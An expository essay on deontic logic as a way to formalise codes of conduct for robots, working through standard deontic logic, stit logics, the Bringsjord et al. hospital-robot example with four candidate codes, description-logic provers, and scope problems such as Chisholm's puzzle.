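# Representing codes of conduct as conditional norms for machine reasoning about permissions

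## What does a machine need in order to read a code of conduct as norms?

A code of conduct is a set of rules that an organisation adopts for the people or machines that act on its behalf. Each rule is a norm, meaning that it obliges, forbids or permits something, usually under some condition. Deontic logic is the study of how conclusions about obligation, permission and prohibition follow from one another. It began in philosophy, and computer scientists now use it too because it lets them write a code of conduct in a form that a program can compute with.

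A machine that works under a code of conduct must determine the normative status of each act it could perform, meaning whether the act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The answer depends on the facts and on which code is in force, that is, which code currently applies to the machine. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes where this check would happen in an autonomous system. Before the system carries out an action proposed by its planner, a separate component compares the proposal with an explicit set of norms and the relevant data. It then returns a judgement on whether the action is acceptable, with an explanation. The planner can be a neural network or any other kind, because the check does not depend on how the proposal was produced. However, the norms must be in a form from which a program can derive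 the answer.

### The parts of a rule

A hospital ward might have a rule that a delivery robot must not enter a patient's room between ten at night and six in the morning. This rule has an agent (the delivery robot), a condition (the time of day), an act (entering a patient's room) and a type (prohibition).

The condition is an ordinary statement, true or false, and here the robot can check it with a clock. Attaching it to the prohibition is harder than it looks. The act also needs care. Georg Henrik von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1951) distinguishes acts, such as theft or smoking, from the individual thefts and smokings that fall under them, and holds that words like "forbidden" apply to acts in the general sense. The ward rule is about entering rooms at night in general, so the robot at the door of room 12 at two in the morning must recognise that particular entry as a case of what the rule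 forbids.

Translating a code of conduct into formal norms can easily leave out the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) separates two readings of a duty with an operator for "brings it about that". For example, a robot may have a duty not to bring it about that a fire door is open, which it meets by leaving the door alone. Or it may have a duty to bring it about that the door is not open, which may mean standing guard against visitors who would prop it open. "No open fire doors at night" could express either duty, so a programmer has to choose.

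### Obligatory, permitted, forbidden

For the type of norm three operators suffice. Ob p means "it is obligatory that p", Pe p "it is permitted that p", and Fo p "it is forbidden that p". (Most of the literature writes O, P and F; the longer spellings keep O free as the name of a code.) With ¬ for "not", the usual definitions start from obligation:

- Pe p = ¬Ob ¬p: an act is permitted if it is not obligatory to refrain from it.
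- Fo p = Ob ¬p: an act is forbidden if it is obligatory to refrain from it.

Von Wright took permission as the basic concept. He called an act forbidden when it is not permitted, and obligatory when omitting it is forbidden. Starting from obligation or prohibition instead gives the same results.

An act is optional if it is neither obligatory nor forbidden. Permitted acts include both obligatory and optional ones, so a robot that has only the information that an act is permitted cannot determine whether it may leave the act undone.

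The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the definitions of obligatory, optional and forbidden by themselves guarantee that every act has at least one of these statuses. It is a further assumption that no act has more than one, equivalent to the principle that obligations never conflict. Under these definitions, an act that the code never mentions counts as permitted, but it is disputable whether silence amounts to permission. This issue is behind the distinction between weak and strong permission.

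### Standard deontic logic

The best-known system built on these operators is standard deontic logic. To ordinary propositional logic, with its rule that p and "if p then q" yield q, it adds two axioms and a rule of inference:

- Distribution (axiom K): Ob(p → q) → (Ob p → Ob q). If it is obligatory that p brings q with it, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
- Axiom D: Ob p → Pe p. What is obligatory is permitted.
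- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, so is Ob p.

Ob is defined using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Relative to any given world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory in the given world holds in them. Ob p is true when p holds in all the acceptable worlds, Pe p when p holds in at least one, and Fo p when p holds in none. Each world must have at least one world that is acceptable relative to it.

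A model with three worlds illustrates how this works. The actual world is w0, and w1 and w2 are the acceptable worlds from the standpoint of all three.

| World | Robot delivers the medicine | Robot signs the record | Robot sounds its alarm | Robot takes the lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 (actual) | no | no | yes | yes |
| w1 (acceptable) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| w2 (acceptable) | yes | yes | no | no |

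The robot delivers the medicine in both acceptable worlds, so delivery is obligatory. It sounds the alarm in neither, so the alarm is forbidden. It takes the lift in one but not the other, so the lift is optional. In the actual world the robot has done nearly everything wrong, but its obligations still hold. No axiom leads from Ob p to p because agents can break obligations.

The same table illustrates the axioms. In both acceptable worlds, the robot signs if it delivers. It also delivers in both, so it must sign in both, which is distribution. Axiom D says that delivery cannot be both obligatory and forbidden. If it were, the robot would both deliver and not deliver in every acceptable world, which is a contradiction because there is at least one such world. If there were no acceptable worlds, everything would be obligatory, because any statement would trivially hold in all of them.

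Necessitation, the oddest of the three, makes it obligatory that the robot either delivers the medicine or does not. Von Wright rejected necessitation and left open whether such empty acts are obligatory. Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, remark that accepting these obligations excludes only normative systems in which nothing is obligatory and everything is permitted, a loss many logicians thought too small to matter. The loss seems even smaller for a robot, because nothing it does could breach such an obligation.

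Necessitation causes worse problems when combined with distribution. If q follows logically from p, necessitation gives Ob(p → q), and distribution then turns Ob p into Ob q. So every logical consequence of an obligatory act is obligatory. For example, if the robot must deliver the medicine, then it must deliver the medicine or pour it down the sink. This is a version of a paradox that the Danish philosopher Alf Ross raised in 1941 about posting or burning a letter. Hilpinen and McNamara trace a related difficulty to Stephen Langton (1150–1228), whose example concerned what a man wills. A version about obligation is that if a man visits his sick father, his father is sick, but the son's duty to visit hardly implies that the father ought to be sick.

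Some logicians reply to Ross that the weaker obligation is true, but strange to mention when one knows the stronger one. For a machine, this reply holds only if the program checks each act against every obligation. Pouring the medicine away satisfies the weaker obligation but violates the stronger one, so a program that looks for an act satisfying any single obligation could wrongly choose it.

The philosopher John Horty raises a different objection, about agency. Suppose a man with five dollars can either keep it or gamble it, and if he gambles he will either win five more or lose the five he has. If worlds with more money are better, he gambles and wins in all the best worlds, so the logic makes gambling obligatory, although the case gives no reason to prefer it to keeping the money. It is still disputed whether the fault lies in the treatment of agency or in the ideal worlds themselves,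 but the example is a reason not to derive a robot's duties directly from a description of how things would ideally turn out.

### Norms and statements about norms

An older doubt is whether logic can apply to commands at all. On the usual account, logic tells us which conclusions must be true if the premises are true, but a command such as "Close the door!" is neither true nor false. In the 1930s, the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen asked how one command can then follow from another, as it often seems to. Hansen, in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, argues that commands lack truth values because they serve a different purpose from descriptions. If a description doesn't match the world, the description is at fault and we call it false, but if the world doesn't match a command, the fault lies with what the agent did and the command is unchanged.

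An early proposal by Walter Dubislav was to describe the world as it would be if a command were carried out, draw an ordinary inference from that description and known facts, and turn the conclusion back into a command. An order to open a locked door then yields an order to unlock it. But this method can go badly wrong. In an example from Hansen, "Sustain your aged parents!", combined with the fact that I can do so only by robbing somebody, yields an order to rob. Similarly, a robot ordered to bring medicine from a cabinet it can open only by force would infer an order to force the cabinet open.

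A more widely accepted response distinguishes a norm from a statement that the norm exists. Hilpinen and McNamara illustrate this with the sentence "The Florida Keys must be evacuated". It is an order that creates an obligation when county authorities issue it before a hurricane, but when a resident passes on the news it is a report, which is true or false depending on whether the authorities gave the order. Similarly, the hospital manager who adopts the ward rule makes a norm, while the nurse who explains it to a visitor makes a statement about one. A robot that classifies an entry as forbidden is also making a statement about a norm, at least if it has no authority to make rules, so its output can be mistaken.

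Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that standard deontic logic does not describe such statements correctly. A legislator can issue two incompatible norms, and then it is true both that p is obligatory according to the system and that ¬p is. Axiom D rules this combination out. The axiom may be a reasonable demand on people who draft codes, but it is sometimes false as a description of the codes they produce.

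### Two families of formalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a question that the distinction leaves open. If statements about obligation are true because of the norms in some code, how do the norms make them true? For example, when a code requires p and also requires q, what about the code determines whether it requires both together? Logicians have approached this question in two ways, and the resulting formalisms differ in what they store.

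Modal logics of obligation, the simplest of which is standard deontic logic, store formulas about what is obligatory and interpret them over possible worlds. Norm-based logics take the norms themselves as data, without truth values, and compute obligations from the norms and the facts. The most influential of these, input/output logic, represents a norm as a pair of a condition and a requirement. In *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) write that perhaps the most striking feature of standard deontic logic is that it represents only the obligations and permissions that result from norms, not the norms themselves.

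Suppose one hospital has a single rule for its robot, "deliver the medicine and return to the charging bay", and another has two rules, "deliver the medicine" and "return to the charging bay". The two codes are equivalent in standard deontic logic because the same worlds are ideal under both. But if each hospital repeals the rule that mentions medicine, the first hospital's robot has no duties left, while the second's must still return to the bay. A program that stores the rules captures this difference automatically. It can also name the rule behind a refusal, which is impossible with only a list of obligations.

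Modal logics have their own advantages. Their operators combine easily with operators for knowledge, time or action, and formulas can nest, so one can write "it is permitted that it be obligatory that p". In input/output logic an obligation is by definition an output, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear what a nested statement would mean there, or how to combine such a logic with a logic of belief or agency. Modal logics can also be used with off-the-shelf theorem provers, because Benzmüller and colleagues translate them into classical higher-order logic, a very expressive general-purpose language. It seems to me a mistake to look for one approach that is best overall.

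### Several agents under one code

Hospital robots work alongside other agents, in a setting called a normative multi-agent system. Pigozzi and van der Torre define this as a system of agents together with explicitly represented norms that the agents can decide whether to follow, where the normative system also specifies how and how far the agents may change the norms. The freedom to disobey is essential because it distinguishes norms from physical constraints such as a locked door, whose effect on a robot can be predicted without deontic logic. When agents can break norms, each must determine what it should do if the others do not comply. Pigozzi and van der Torre list deriving obligations without assuming general compliance among the field's open challenges.

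### From von Wright to machine ethics

The comparison of obligation with necessity is much older than symbolic logic. Fourteenth-century philosophers used the equivalences between obligation, permission and prohibition, and Leibniz defined the permitted as what is possible for a good person to do and the obligatory as what is necessary for one. Modern deontic logic dates from von Wright's 1951 paper, which included a mechanical truth-table test for whether a formula is a logical truth. The number of cases to check grows quickly, from 15 for two acts to over four billion for five.

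Von Wright's operators applied to names of acts, not to whole statements. A formula therefore could not mix a fact with an obligation, so he could not directly express a rule such as "if it is night, entering is forbidden." He could say only that one act commits an agent to another, as promising does to keeping the promise. He also noted that obligations may be relative to a code: "What is obligatory within one moral code, may be forbidden within another."

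Later logicians applied the operators to statements, which removed the restriction on mixed formulas, and they added necessitation. In 1957 Jaakko Hintikka and Stig Kanger supplied versions of the possible-worlds interpretation. The result was standard deontic logic. Hilpinen and McNamara think the name is misleading, because most researchers reject at least one of the system's theorems on some prominent reading of "obligatory". It has served mainly as a baseline against which researchers measure their improvements. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000.

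By 2005, researchers in artificial intelligence had begun to ask how a machine might reason about its own conduct. The programme of the AAAI (2005) symposium on machine ethics ranged from Asimov's laws of robotics to a household robot based on utilitarianism, and it included a paper titled "Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic". The example of two hospital robots under four candidate codes comes from that line of work.

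## How can a whole code be the condition of an obligation?

The condition of a rule can be a fact about the world, as in "if it is night, the robot must not enter", or a fact about the rules, such as that a certain code is in force. A programmer can name the code J and treat J as a statement that is true exactly when the code is in force. The conditional "if J, then robot R1 must do this" makes the duty depend on the code as a whole. A program can assume that J is true, derive the duties that follow, then drop the assumption and try another code on the same facts.

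In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) used this device to compare four codes for two hospital robots.

### Two robots, two patients, four codes

The example takes place in 2020, then well in the future. Robots R1 and R2 work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but should gradually come off it as her strength returns. R2 looks after patient H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain, which only a very costly drug can control. The example considers two acts, both harmful:

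- *term*: R1 ends H1's life support without human authorisation, so that her organs can go to five people who would otherwise soon die on waiting lists.
- *delay*: R2 holds back H2's pain medication to save money for a hospital that is short of it.

Code J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J* extends it to R2. Code O is closer to common sense and applies to R2, and O* extends it to R1. With Ob₁ p for "R1 ought to see to it that p" and Ob₂ p for the same duty of R2, the codes are:

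- J → Ob₁ term
- O → Ob₂ ¬delay
- J* → J, and J* → Ob₂ delay
- O* → O, and O* → Ob₁ ¬term

The conditional J* → J means that whenever J* is in force, J is too. J* therefore includes J's duty for R1 to end life support, and it adds a duty for R2. Similarly, O* implies O, which gives R2 a duty, and O* adds a duty for R1.

| Code in force | What R1 must do | What R2 must do |
|---|---|---|
| J | end H1's life support | (no rule) |
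| O | (no rule) | give H2 the pain medication without delay |
| J* | end H1's life support | delay H2's pain medication |
| O* | keep H1 on life support | give H2 the pain medication without delay |

Where the table has "no rule", the robot's status is unsettled. Whether R1 may end life support under O depends on whether one treats an action as permitted when the code has no rule about it.

Small slips in stating these codes can change who has which duty. Bringsjord and colleagues give R2 the duty to delay in their formula for J*, but their English paraphrase gives it to R1, evidently by mistake. They also write each starred code without brackets, as in J* → J ∧ J* → Ob₂ delay. Under the common convention that "and" binds more tightly than "if", a program could read this as "if J*, then if J and J* both hold, R2 must delay". On that reading, J* no longer implies J, and R1 has no duty.

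Only the motive for J is utilitarian. Its formula does not include the comparison of five lives with one, so R1 would still have to end the life support if all five people on the waiting lists had received organs from elsewhere. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, object that deontic logic suits ethical systems made up of laws, but not systems that judge acts by their consequences. They are right about J as written. A longer condition, such as "if at least five people would otherwise die", would fix this case, but whoever writes the code would then have done the weighing in advance, and the robot would only look up the result.

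### Acts that must be provably permissible

The example illustrates a general proposal by Bringsjord and colleagues to let robots perform only actions that "can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". They want people to know ahead of time, with reasons in clear English, that a robot will keep to the code its overseers chose. Bringsjord (2006), in *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, breaks this into four steps. People choose an ethical theory or a set of rules, formalise it in a deontic logic, mechanise the logic, and then require a proof of permissibility for every action the robot takes.

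Bringsjord and colleagues do not favour any one ethical theory. A hospital could combine several, with utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and strict duties about mercy killing. The proofs draw on the formalised code, on general truths about time, events and agents, and on facts about the place, such as the hospital's floor plan. Bringsjord and colleagues estimate that these would total no more than four million formulas. If the program cannot settle a question, the robot suspends its activity while people settle it using an interactive prover.

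They prefer proof to testing because a robot can pass every test so far and still fail the next one. A blunter version in Bringsjord's slides is "Enumerative induction will get us killed." Proof reduces the need for testing but doesn't remove it, because a proof guarantees its conclusion only if the premises are true, and on a ward many premises come from sensors and records. For example, a robot might prove that it may give a drug to H2, then misread a wristband and give the drug to the wrong person.

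The robot must also prove that an act is permitted, and failing to find a prohibition is not enough. Such a proof is easy to find for obligatory acts. For example, O* yields Ob₂ ¬delay, and what is obligatory is permitted. For acts that a code leaves out, there may be no proof of either permission or prohibition.

Bringsjord and colleagues add that robots must perform the actions that are obligatory for them, subject to ties and conflicts. Otherwise, a robot could comply by standing still whenever that was permissible, leaving H2 in pain.

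### What an agent ought to see to

Standard deontic logic does not represent the robots themselves, because Ob p leaves open who should bring p about. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a logic of agency that John Horty published in 2001 and Yuko Murakami axiomatised in 2004. Such logics are called "stit" logics, for "sees to it that". This one has both Ob₁ p and a formula for "R1 sees to it that p", written here as Do₁ p. Ob₁ p expresses what R1 ought to do, and Bringsjord and colleagues stress that it does not mean "it ought to be the case that R1 sees to it that p".

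A model in this logic represents a single moment of choice. It contains a set of worlds, each a way the moment could turn out, and each agent's options divide that set into separate groups. The agent chooses a group, and the other agents' choices help determine which world in it becomes actual. Do₁ p is true when p holds in every world of the group that R1 chooses. Every combination of the agents' choices must be possible, so no agent can take away another's options.

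*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) illustrates this with two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other on a two-lane road. Each can keep left or right, which gives four worlds, and they collide in two of them. By keeping left, Jade sees to it that she is on the left, but she does not see to it that they avoid a collision, because that also depends on Kai. If the law obliges both to keep left and both obey, together they avoid a collision. The hospital example has the same structure, with two robots that have two options each.

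Horty derives obligations from the value of worlds. As *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) explains, an agent cannot influence the other agents' choices and so can regard them jointly as a state of nature. One choice dominates another if its results are at least as good in every such state and better in some. When an agent has finitely many choices, it ought to see to it that p if every undominated choice guarantees p.

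On this definition Horty's gambler no longer has a duty to gamble. Gambling could turn out better or worse than keeping the money, so neither choice dominates. Obligations can exist even where there is no best option. *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (Murakami 2007) gives an example in which an agent picks a number and larger numbers are always better. The agent ought to pick a number above two, even though there is always a better choice than the one it makes.

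### Four outcomes and four queries

Bringsjord and colleagues compare the codes by grading the four possible combinations of acts. A plus marks a good outcome, a minus marks a bad one, and exclamation marks intensify the grade.

| | R2 gives the medication | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps H1 on life support | +!! (best) | − (bad) |
| R1 ends the life support | −! (very bad) | −!! (worst) |

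Each cell becomes a conditional. The one for the best outcome is Do₁ ¬term ∧ Do₂ ¬delay → (+!!). The outcomes are symbols instead of numbers to leave open how people measure them, since numbers would suggest a utilitarian sum.

They then use the prover to check, for each code, whether (+!!) follows if that code is in force. It does for O*, but not for J, O or J*.

Under J, R1 ends the life support, so the outcome is bad whatever R2 does. Under J*, the outcome is the worst possible. Code O fails because its one rule, though humane, only has R2 give the medication and does not rule out R1 ending the life support. O* succeeds because it has a rule for each robot, and together the rules guarantee the best outcome. A code can therefore guarantee an outcome only if it covers every agent whose acts could prevent it.

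A "no" means that no proof exists, which one can show with a countermodel, a situation where all the premises hold but (+!!) does not. In 2005, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello had implemented Horty's logic in Athena, an interactive proof system. According to Lyon and van Berkel, the implementation could verify proofs but had no search procedure that was sure to stop, and it gave no explanation when a search failed. Lyon and van Berkel's own algorithm returns either a proof or a countermodel for any formula of the logic. The hospital's managers could thus learn why code O falls short from a countermodel describing the case where R1 ends the life support. Lyon and van Berkel also note that deciding formulas is NEXPTIME-complete for stit logic with several agents, even without obligations, so in the worst cases the time needed grows extremely fast with the length of the formula. This is a reason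 for caution about codes with millions of formulas, although the hospital example is tiny.

The ethical judgement in the example lies in how the outcomes are graded. J* also determines what both robots do, so the same procedure would select it if the person grading put the organ transplants and the savings first and therefore graded its outcome highest. Bringsjord and colleagues would probably accept this, since they want human overseers to choose the ethics.

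The grading also fits awkwardly with Horty's logic. In the table, R1 does better by keeping H1 on life support whether R2 gives the medication or delays it, and R2 does better by giving the medication whatever R1 does. If these grades were the values in Horty's definition, both duties of O* would follow from dominance even with no code in force. Ob₁ term would also be false, and since J implies Ob₁ term, J could not be in force. The example avoids this by keeping the grades separate from the obligations, which the codes stipulate. It therefore uses Horty's operators but not his account of where obligations come from.

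### From "ought" to "does"

There is a gap in the argument as told so far. The codes yield statements about what the robots ought to do, but the rules for outcomes start from what they do. Bringsjord and colleagues bridge the gap with what they call a natural and key assumption, that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations:

Ob₁ Ob₁ p → Do₁ p, and likewise for R2.

If R1 ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p, then R1 does see to it that p. A note gives the example of a meeting to explain the double "ought". You may have a plain obligation to arrive on time, but it is more severe if you are also obliged to see to it that you have that obligation.

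The codes, however, contain only single "oughts". For R1 under O*, the proof has to go as follows:

1. Suppose O*.
2. Ob₁ ¬term, from step 1 and the conditional O* → Ob₁ ¬term.
3. Ob₁ Ob₁ ¬term, from step 2 and a further principle, Ob₁ p → Ob₁ Ob₁ p.
4. Do₁ ¬term, from step 3 and the assumption about stringent obligations.

The same steps give Do₂ ¬delay for R2, starting from O* → O and O → Ob₂ ¬delay. The rule for the best cell then yields (+!!). Step 3 uses the principle that if an agent ought to see to something, then it ought to see to it that it ought to see to that thing. Bringsjord and colleagues do not state this principle.

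This principle does hold in the models of Lyon and van Berkel. There, each agent has one fixed set of ideal worlds for the moment of choice, and Ob₁ p is true when p holds in all of R1's ideal worlds. Since the set does not vary from world to world, Ob₁ p is true in every world or in none. If it is true in every world, it is true in all the ideal ones, so Ob₁ Ob₁ p is true too.

But the repair makes the assumption much stronger than it sounds. If every obligation is also an obligation to be obliged, then every obligation is stringent, and the assumption amounts to Ob₁ p → Do₁ p, which means that R1 does whatever it ought to do. This removes the distinction in the meeting example.

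The logic itself cannot supply the assumption either. In the cycling example, Jade might break the law by keeping right. She still ought to keep left, and therefore also ought to see to it that she ought to, but she does not keep left. Bringsjord and colleagues liken their formula to a theorem of ordinary modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. The closest counterpart for duties would be that if R1 possibly ought to do something, it ought to do it. That holds in these models, but it only lets us infer one statement about duty from another.

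Lokhorst (2011), in *Computational Meta-Ethics*, describes a robot that screens systems of logic before reasoning with them. A system fails one of the robot's tests if it has the theorem "if A is obligatory, then A is the case". Bringsjord and colleagues use this assumption only as a premise about two particular robots, so their system does not strictly fail the test. Within their example, however, the premise still makes it contradictory to say that R1 ought to keep H1 on life support and fails to do so, so one cannot use the formalisation to work out what R2 should do if R1 malfunctions. They acknowledge a limitation of this kind, since their standard makes no provision for situations in which someone has already violated an obligation, as human colleagues certainly will.

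### How much the agent logic adds

Horty's logic was meant to improve on standard deontic logic, and it does represent who has each duty. Murakami (2004), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic*, found little other improvement in a simplified version. Its obligation operators obey the same distribution and necessitation principles as Ob in the standard system, so the familiar paradoxes return. In Ross's paradox, for example, R2's duty to deliver the medication again implies a duty of "delivery or sink".

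Her completeness proof explains part of this result. As Murakami reported in 2007, every consistent formula has a finite model in which each world has the value 0 or 1. What one can prove in the logic therefore depends only on the division into acceptable and unacceptable worlds, as in standard deontic logic, and not on finer gradations of value.

One possible remedy is to read "sees to it that" more strictly, so that R2 sees to it that p only if its choice guarantees p and p could have failed. Suppose R2 can only deliver the medication or pour it away. "Delivery or sink" is then true whatever R2 does, so R2 cannot see to it in the strict sense, and the odd obligation no longer follows. But Murakami points out that a stronger version of the paradox returns under the natural assumption that an agent can do what it ought to do. Suppose R2 could also leave the medication in the cabinet. "Delivery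 or sink" could then fail, so R2 can see to it, and the odd obligation follows again. Murakami suggests an even stricter operator, which requires the agent's choice to match exactly what the command specifies.

### The same codes in a description logic

Because the agent logic differs so little from standard deontic logic, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, drop the agent operators and restate the example in the standard logic. A robot's act becomes a plain statement, such as act(R1, term), and O* becomes two conditionals, O* → O and O* → Ob ¬act(R1, term). They explicitly treat every starred code this way, so J* implies J.

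The change weakens R1's duty under O*. In the original, R1 ought to see to it that H1's life support does not end, which could include stopping someone else from ending it. In the restated version, R1 only has a duty not to end it itself. But the change also makes the four grades cover every case, because R1 either performs the act or does not. In the agent logic, R1 might see to neither result, for instance by leaving the life support on an unreliable battery, and then no rule assigns a grade.

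Furbach and colleagues then translate the formulas into ALC, a basic description logic. Description logics are languages for defining classes of things and the relations between them, and efficient provers for them already exist. In the translation the things are possible worlds, a statement becomes the class of worlds where it is true, and a relation r links each world to the worlds that are acceptable from its standpoint:

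- Ob p becomes ∀r.p, the class of worlds from which r leads only to p-worlds.
- Pe p becomes ∃r.p, the class of worlds from which r leads to at least one p-world.
- Axiom D, that what is obligatory is permitted, becomes the seriality axiom ⊤ ⊑ ∃r.⊤, which means that r leads from every world to some world.

To find out whether O* ensures the best outcome, they ask the prover to look for a counterexample. Let N stand for the four codes and the rules for outcomes, written as conditionals. The query is whether

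N ∧ O* ∧ Pe ¬(+!!)

is satisfiable, that is, whether O* could be in force while some acceptable world lacks the best outcome.

Suppose there is such an acceptable world, one without the outcome (+!!). Because O* is in force, R1 does not end the life support in any acceptable world. Because O* implies O, R2 does not delay the medication in any acceptable world either. Neither robot therefore performs its harmful act in the supposed world, so by the rule for the best cell its outcome is (+!!). This contradicts the supposition, so the formula is unsatisfiable and O* passes.

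The last step works only if the rules for outcomes hold in the acceptable worlds as well as in the actual one. Furbach and colleagues guarantee this in one version by adding an obligatory copy of each rule, and in another by placing the rules in the part of the description logic that applies to every world. For J, J* and O, the corresponding formulas are satisfiable. With O, for example, there can be an acceptable world in which R2 gives the medication and R1 ends the life support.

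This derivation doesn't use the seriality axiom, because the query already includes the assumption that an acceptable world exists. The axiom matters for checking the code for contradictions, which should be done first. A code with contradictory duties has no acceptable worlds, so it would pass the query for any outcome. With the axiom, such a code is unsatisfiable on its own, and the prover can expose the contradiction before anyone relies on the result.

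Furbach and colleagues ran the test on Hyper, a general theorem prover for first-order logic. It took about 0.05 seconds, or 2.6 seconds including the time to convert the input to the right format. Pellet, a reasoner built for description logics, took 2.5 seconds. The example is too small to show how either program would perform on a hospital's full rulebook. In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015), a shorter version of the work, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg mention that applications already using Hyper for other reasoning, such as a question-answering system, can easily add reasoning about norms.

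The query concerns acceptable worlds, so it establishes Ob (+!!), that the best outcome ought to come about if O* is in force. Furbach and colleagues describe it as a test of whether the best outcome "will come to pass", but a test about the actual world would use N ∧ O* ∧ ¬(+!!), which is satisfiable. O* can be in force, with both robots behaving well in every acceptable world, while in the actual world R1 ends the life support. Bringsjord and colleagues reach a conclusion about the actual world only because they assume that the robots do what they ought. Both versions support the conclusion that if the robots comply with O*, the best outcome follows.

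Compliance then depends on how the robots are built. A component that blocks any act not proven to be permitted could stop R1 from ending the life support, so the assumption of obedience might hold by design for that duty. But it cannot make R2 deliver the medication if the lift breaks down or the drug is out of stock.

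## Why is "if this, then you ought" hard to write down?

Each of the hospital codes has rules of the form J → Ob₁ term, with the "if" outside the obligation. One could also put the "if" inside and write Ob₁(J → term). Logicians call the outside version narrow scope, because the operator covers only the act, and the inside version wide scope, because the operator covers the whole conditional. For any condition p and requirement q:

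- Narrow scope: p → Ob q. If p holds, it is obligatory that q.
- Wide scope: Ob(p → q). It is obligatory that q holds if p does.

Both are natural readings of a sentence such as "if H2 is in pain, R2 must bring the drug", but they lead to different conclusions.

Suppose H2 is in pain. The narrow reading implies that R2 ought to bring the drug, but the wide reading does not. In standard deontic logic, Ob concerns only the acceptable worlds, and H2 may be free of pain in all of them. "If H2 is in pain, R2 brings the drug" is then true in every acceptable world, even if R2 never brings the drug. Furbach and colleagues consider this the most obvious disadvantage of wide scope and prefer narrow scope for conditional norms.

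### Asking about a code that is not in force

Narrow scope has its own problem, caused by the arrow. In propositional logic, p → q is true whenever p is false, so if J is not in force, J → Ob q is true for every q. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, give this as a reason not to define conditional obligation with the arrow.

Suppose the hospital runs under O*, and R1's stored facts include ¬J. R1 can then prove that if J is in force, R1 ought to end H1's life support. It can also prove that if J is in force, R1 ought not to end it, and that if J is in force, R1 ought to repaint the ward. A manager who asks what J would require before adopting it will be told that J requires everything.

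Denying that J has a certain rule is no easier. "J does not require R1 to end life support" would become ¬(J → Ob₁ term), which is equivalent to J ∧ ¬Ob₁ term. So denying that J contains the rule would also assert that J is in force.

Bringsjord and colleagues avoid this in their comparison because they assume each code in turn and never include ¬J among their premises. But the result is a fact about which proofs exist, and the formulas do not express it, so a robot could not use it in a further rule such as "if J would require something that O* forbids, tell the manager". The programmer must also remove ¬J from the facts before every question about J.

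### Conditions that can never cancel a duty

Exceptions cause a separate problem. The formula p → Ob q implies (p ∧ r) → Ob q for any r, so adding a condition never removes a duty. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, use a salt shaker to illustrate why this is wrong. I should let you use mine if you ask, but not if you ask and I know it contains poison.

In the hospital, code O requires R2 not to delay H2's medication. Suppose the managers add an exception, that R2 must wait while a doctor is examining H2:

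- O → Ob₂ ¬delay
- (O ∧ exam) → Ob₂ delay

When a doctor is examining H2 under code O, both rules apply, and axiom D makes the two duties contradictory. Worse, R2 can prove from the rules alone that O is never in force during an examination. A drafter could rewrite the general rule as (O ∧ ¬exam) → Ob₂ ¬delay, but would have to add a similar condition for every other exception, and R2 could not derive any duty without first establishing that none of the exceptions applied.

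With wide scope the two rules are consistent, but they oddly imply that a doctor ought not to examine H2 while O is in force. If O and exam both held in an acceptable world, R2 would both delay and not delay there, so no acceptable world can have both. The managers only meant to say what R2 should do during an examination.

### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle that no mixture of the two forms can solve. It concerns contrary-to-duty norms, which specify what to do once another norm has been broken. A hospital code needs many such norms, such as "if the medication is late, alert a nurse". In Chisholm's example, Jones ought to go to help his neighbours, and if he goes he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming, and in fact he does not go.

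Furbach and colleagues use a version about theft:

1. He ought not to steal.
2. He steals.
3. If he steals, he ought to be punished for stealing.
4. If he does not steal, he ought not to be punished for stealing.

These sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. A good formalisation should preserve both features. Furbach and colleagues compare three:

| Sentence | Mixed | All wide | All narrow |
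|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ob ¬steal | Ob ¬steal | Ob ¬steal |
| 2 | steal | steal | steal |
| 3 | steal → Ob punish | Ob(steal → punish) | steal → Ob punish |
| 4 | Ob(¬steal → ¬punish) | Ob(¬steal → ¬punish) | ¬steal → Ob ¬punish |

The mixed version follows the English most closely, but it is contradictory:

- Sentences 2 and 3 give Ob punish.
- Sentence 4 gives Ob ¬steal → Ob ¬punish, by distribution.
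- With sentence 1, this gives Ob ¬punish.
- Axiom D turns Ob punish into Pe punish, which means ¬Ob ¬punish, and this contradicts the previous line.

In the all-wide version, sentence 3 is redundant. In any world where he does not steal, "if he steals, he is punished" is trivially true, so Ob ¬steal already implies Ob(steal → punish), and likewise Ob(steal → reward). This version also yields the wrong duty, since sentences 1 and 4 still give Ob ¬punish and nothing gives Ob punish.

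In the all-narrow version, sentence 4 is redundant because he does steal, which makes any conditional that begins with ¬steal true. Similarly, any conditional about code J is true when J is not in force.

The remaining combination, with sentence 3 wide and sentence 4 narrow, makes both conditionals redundant. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, use all four combinations of scope in a course where students can search for proofs and counterexamples with software. They move from standard deontic logic to a two-place operator because of the puzzle.

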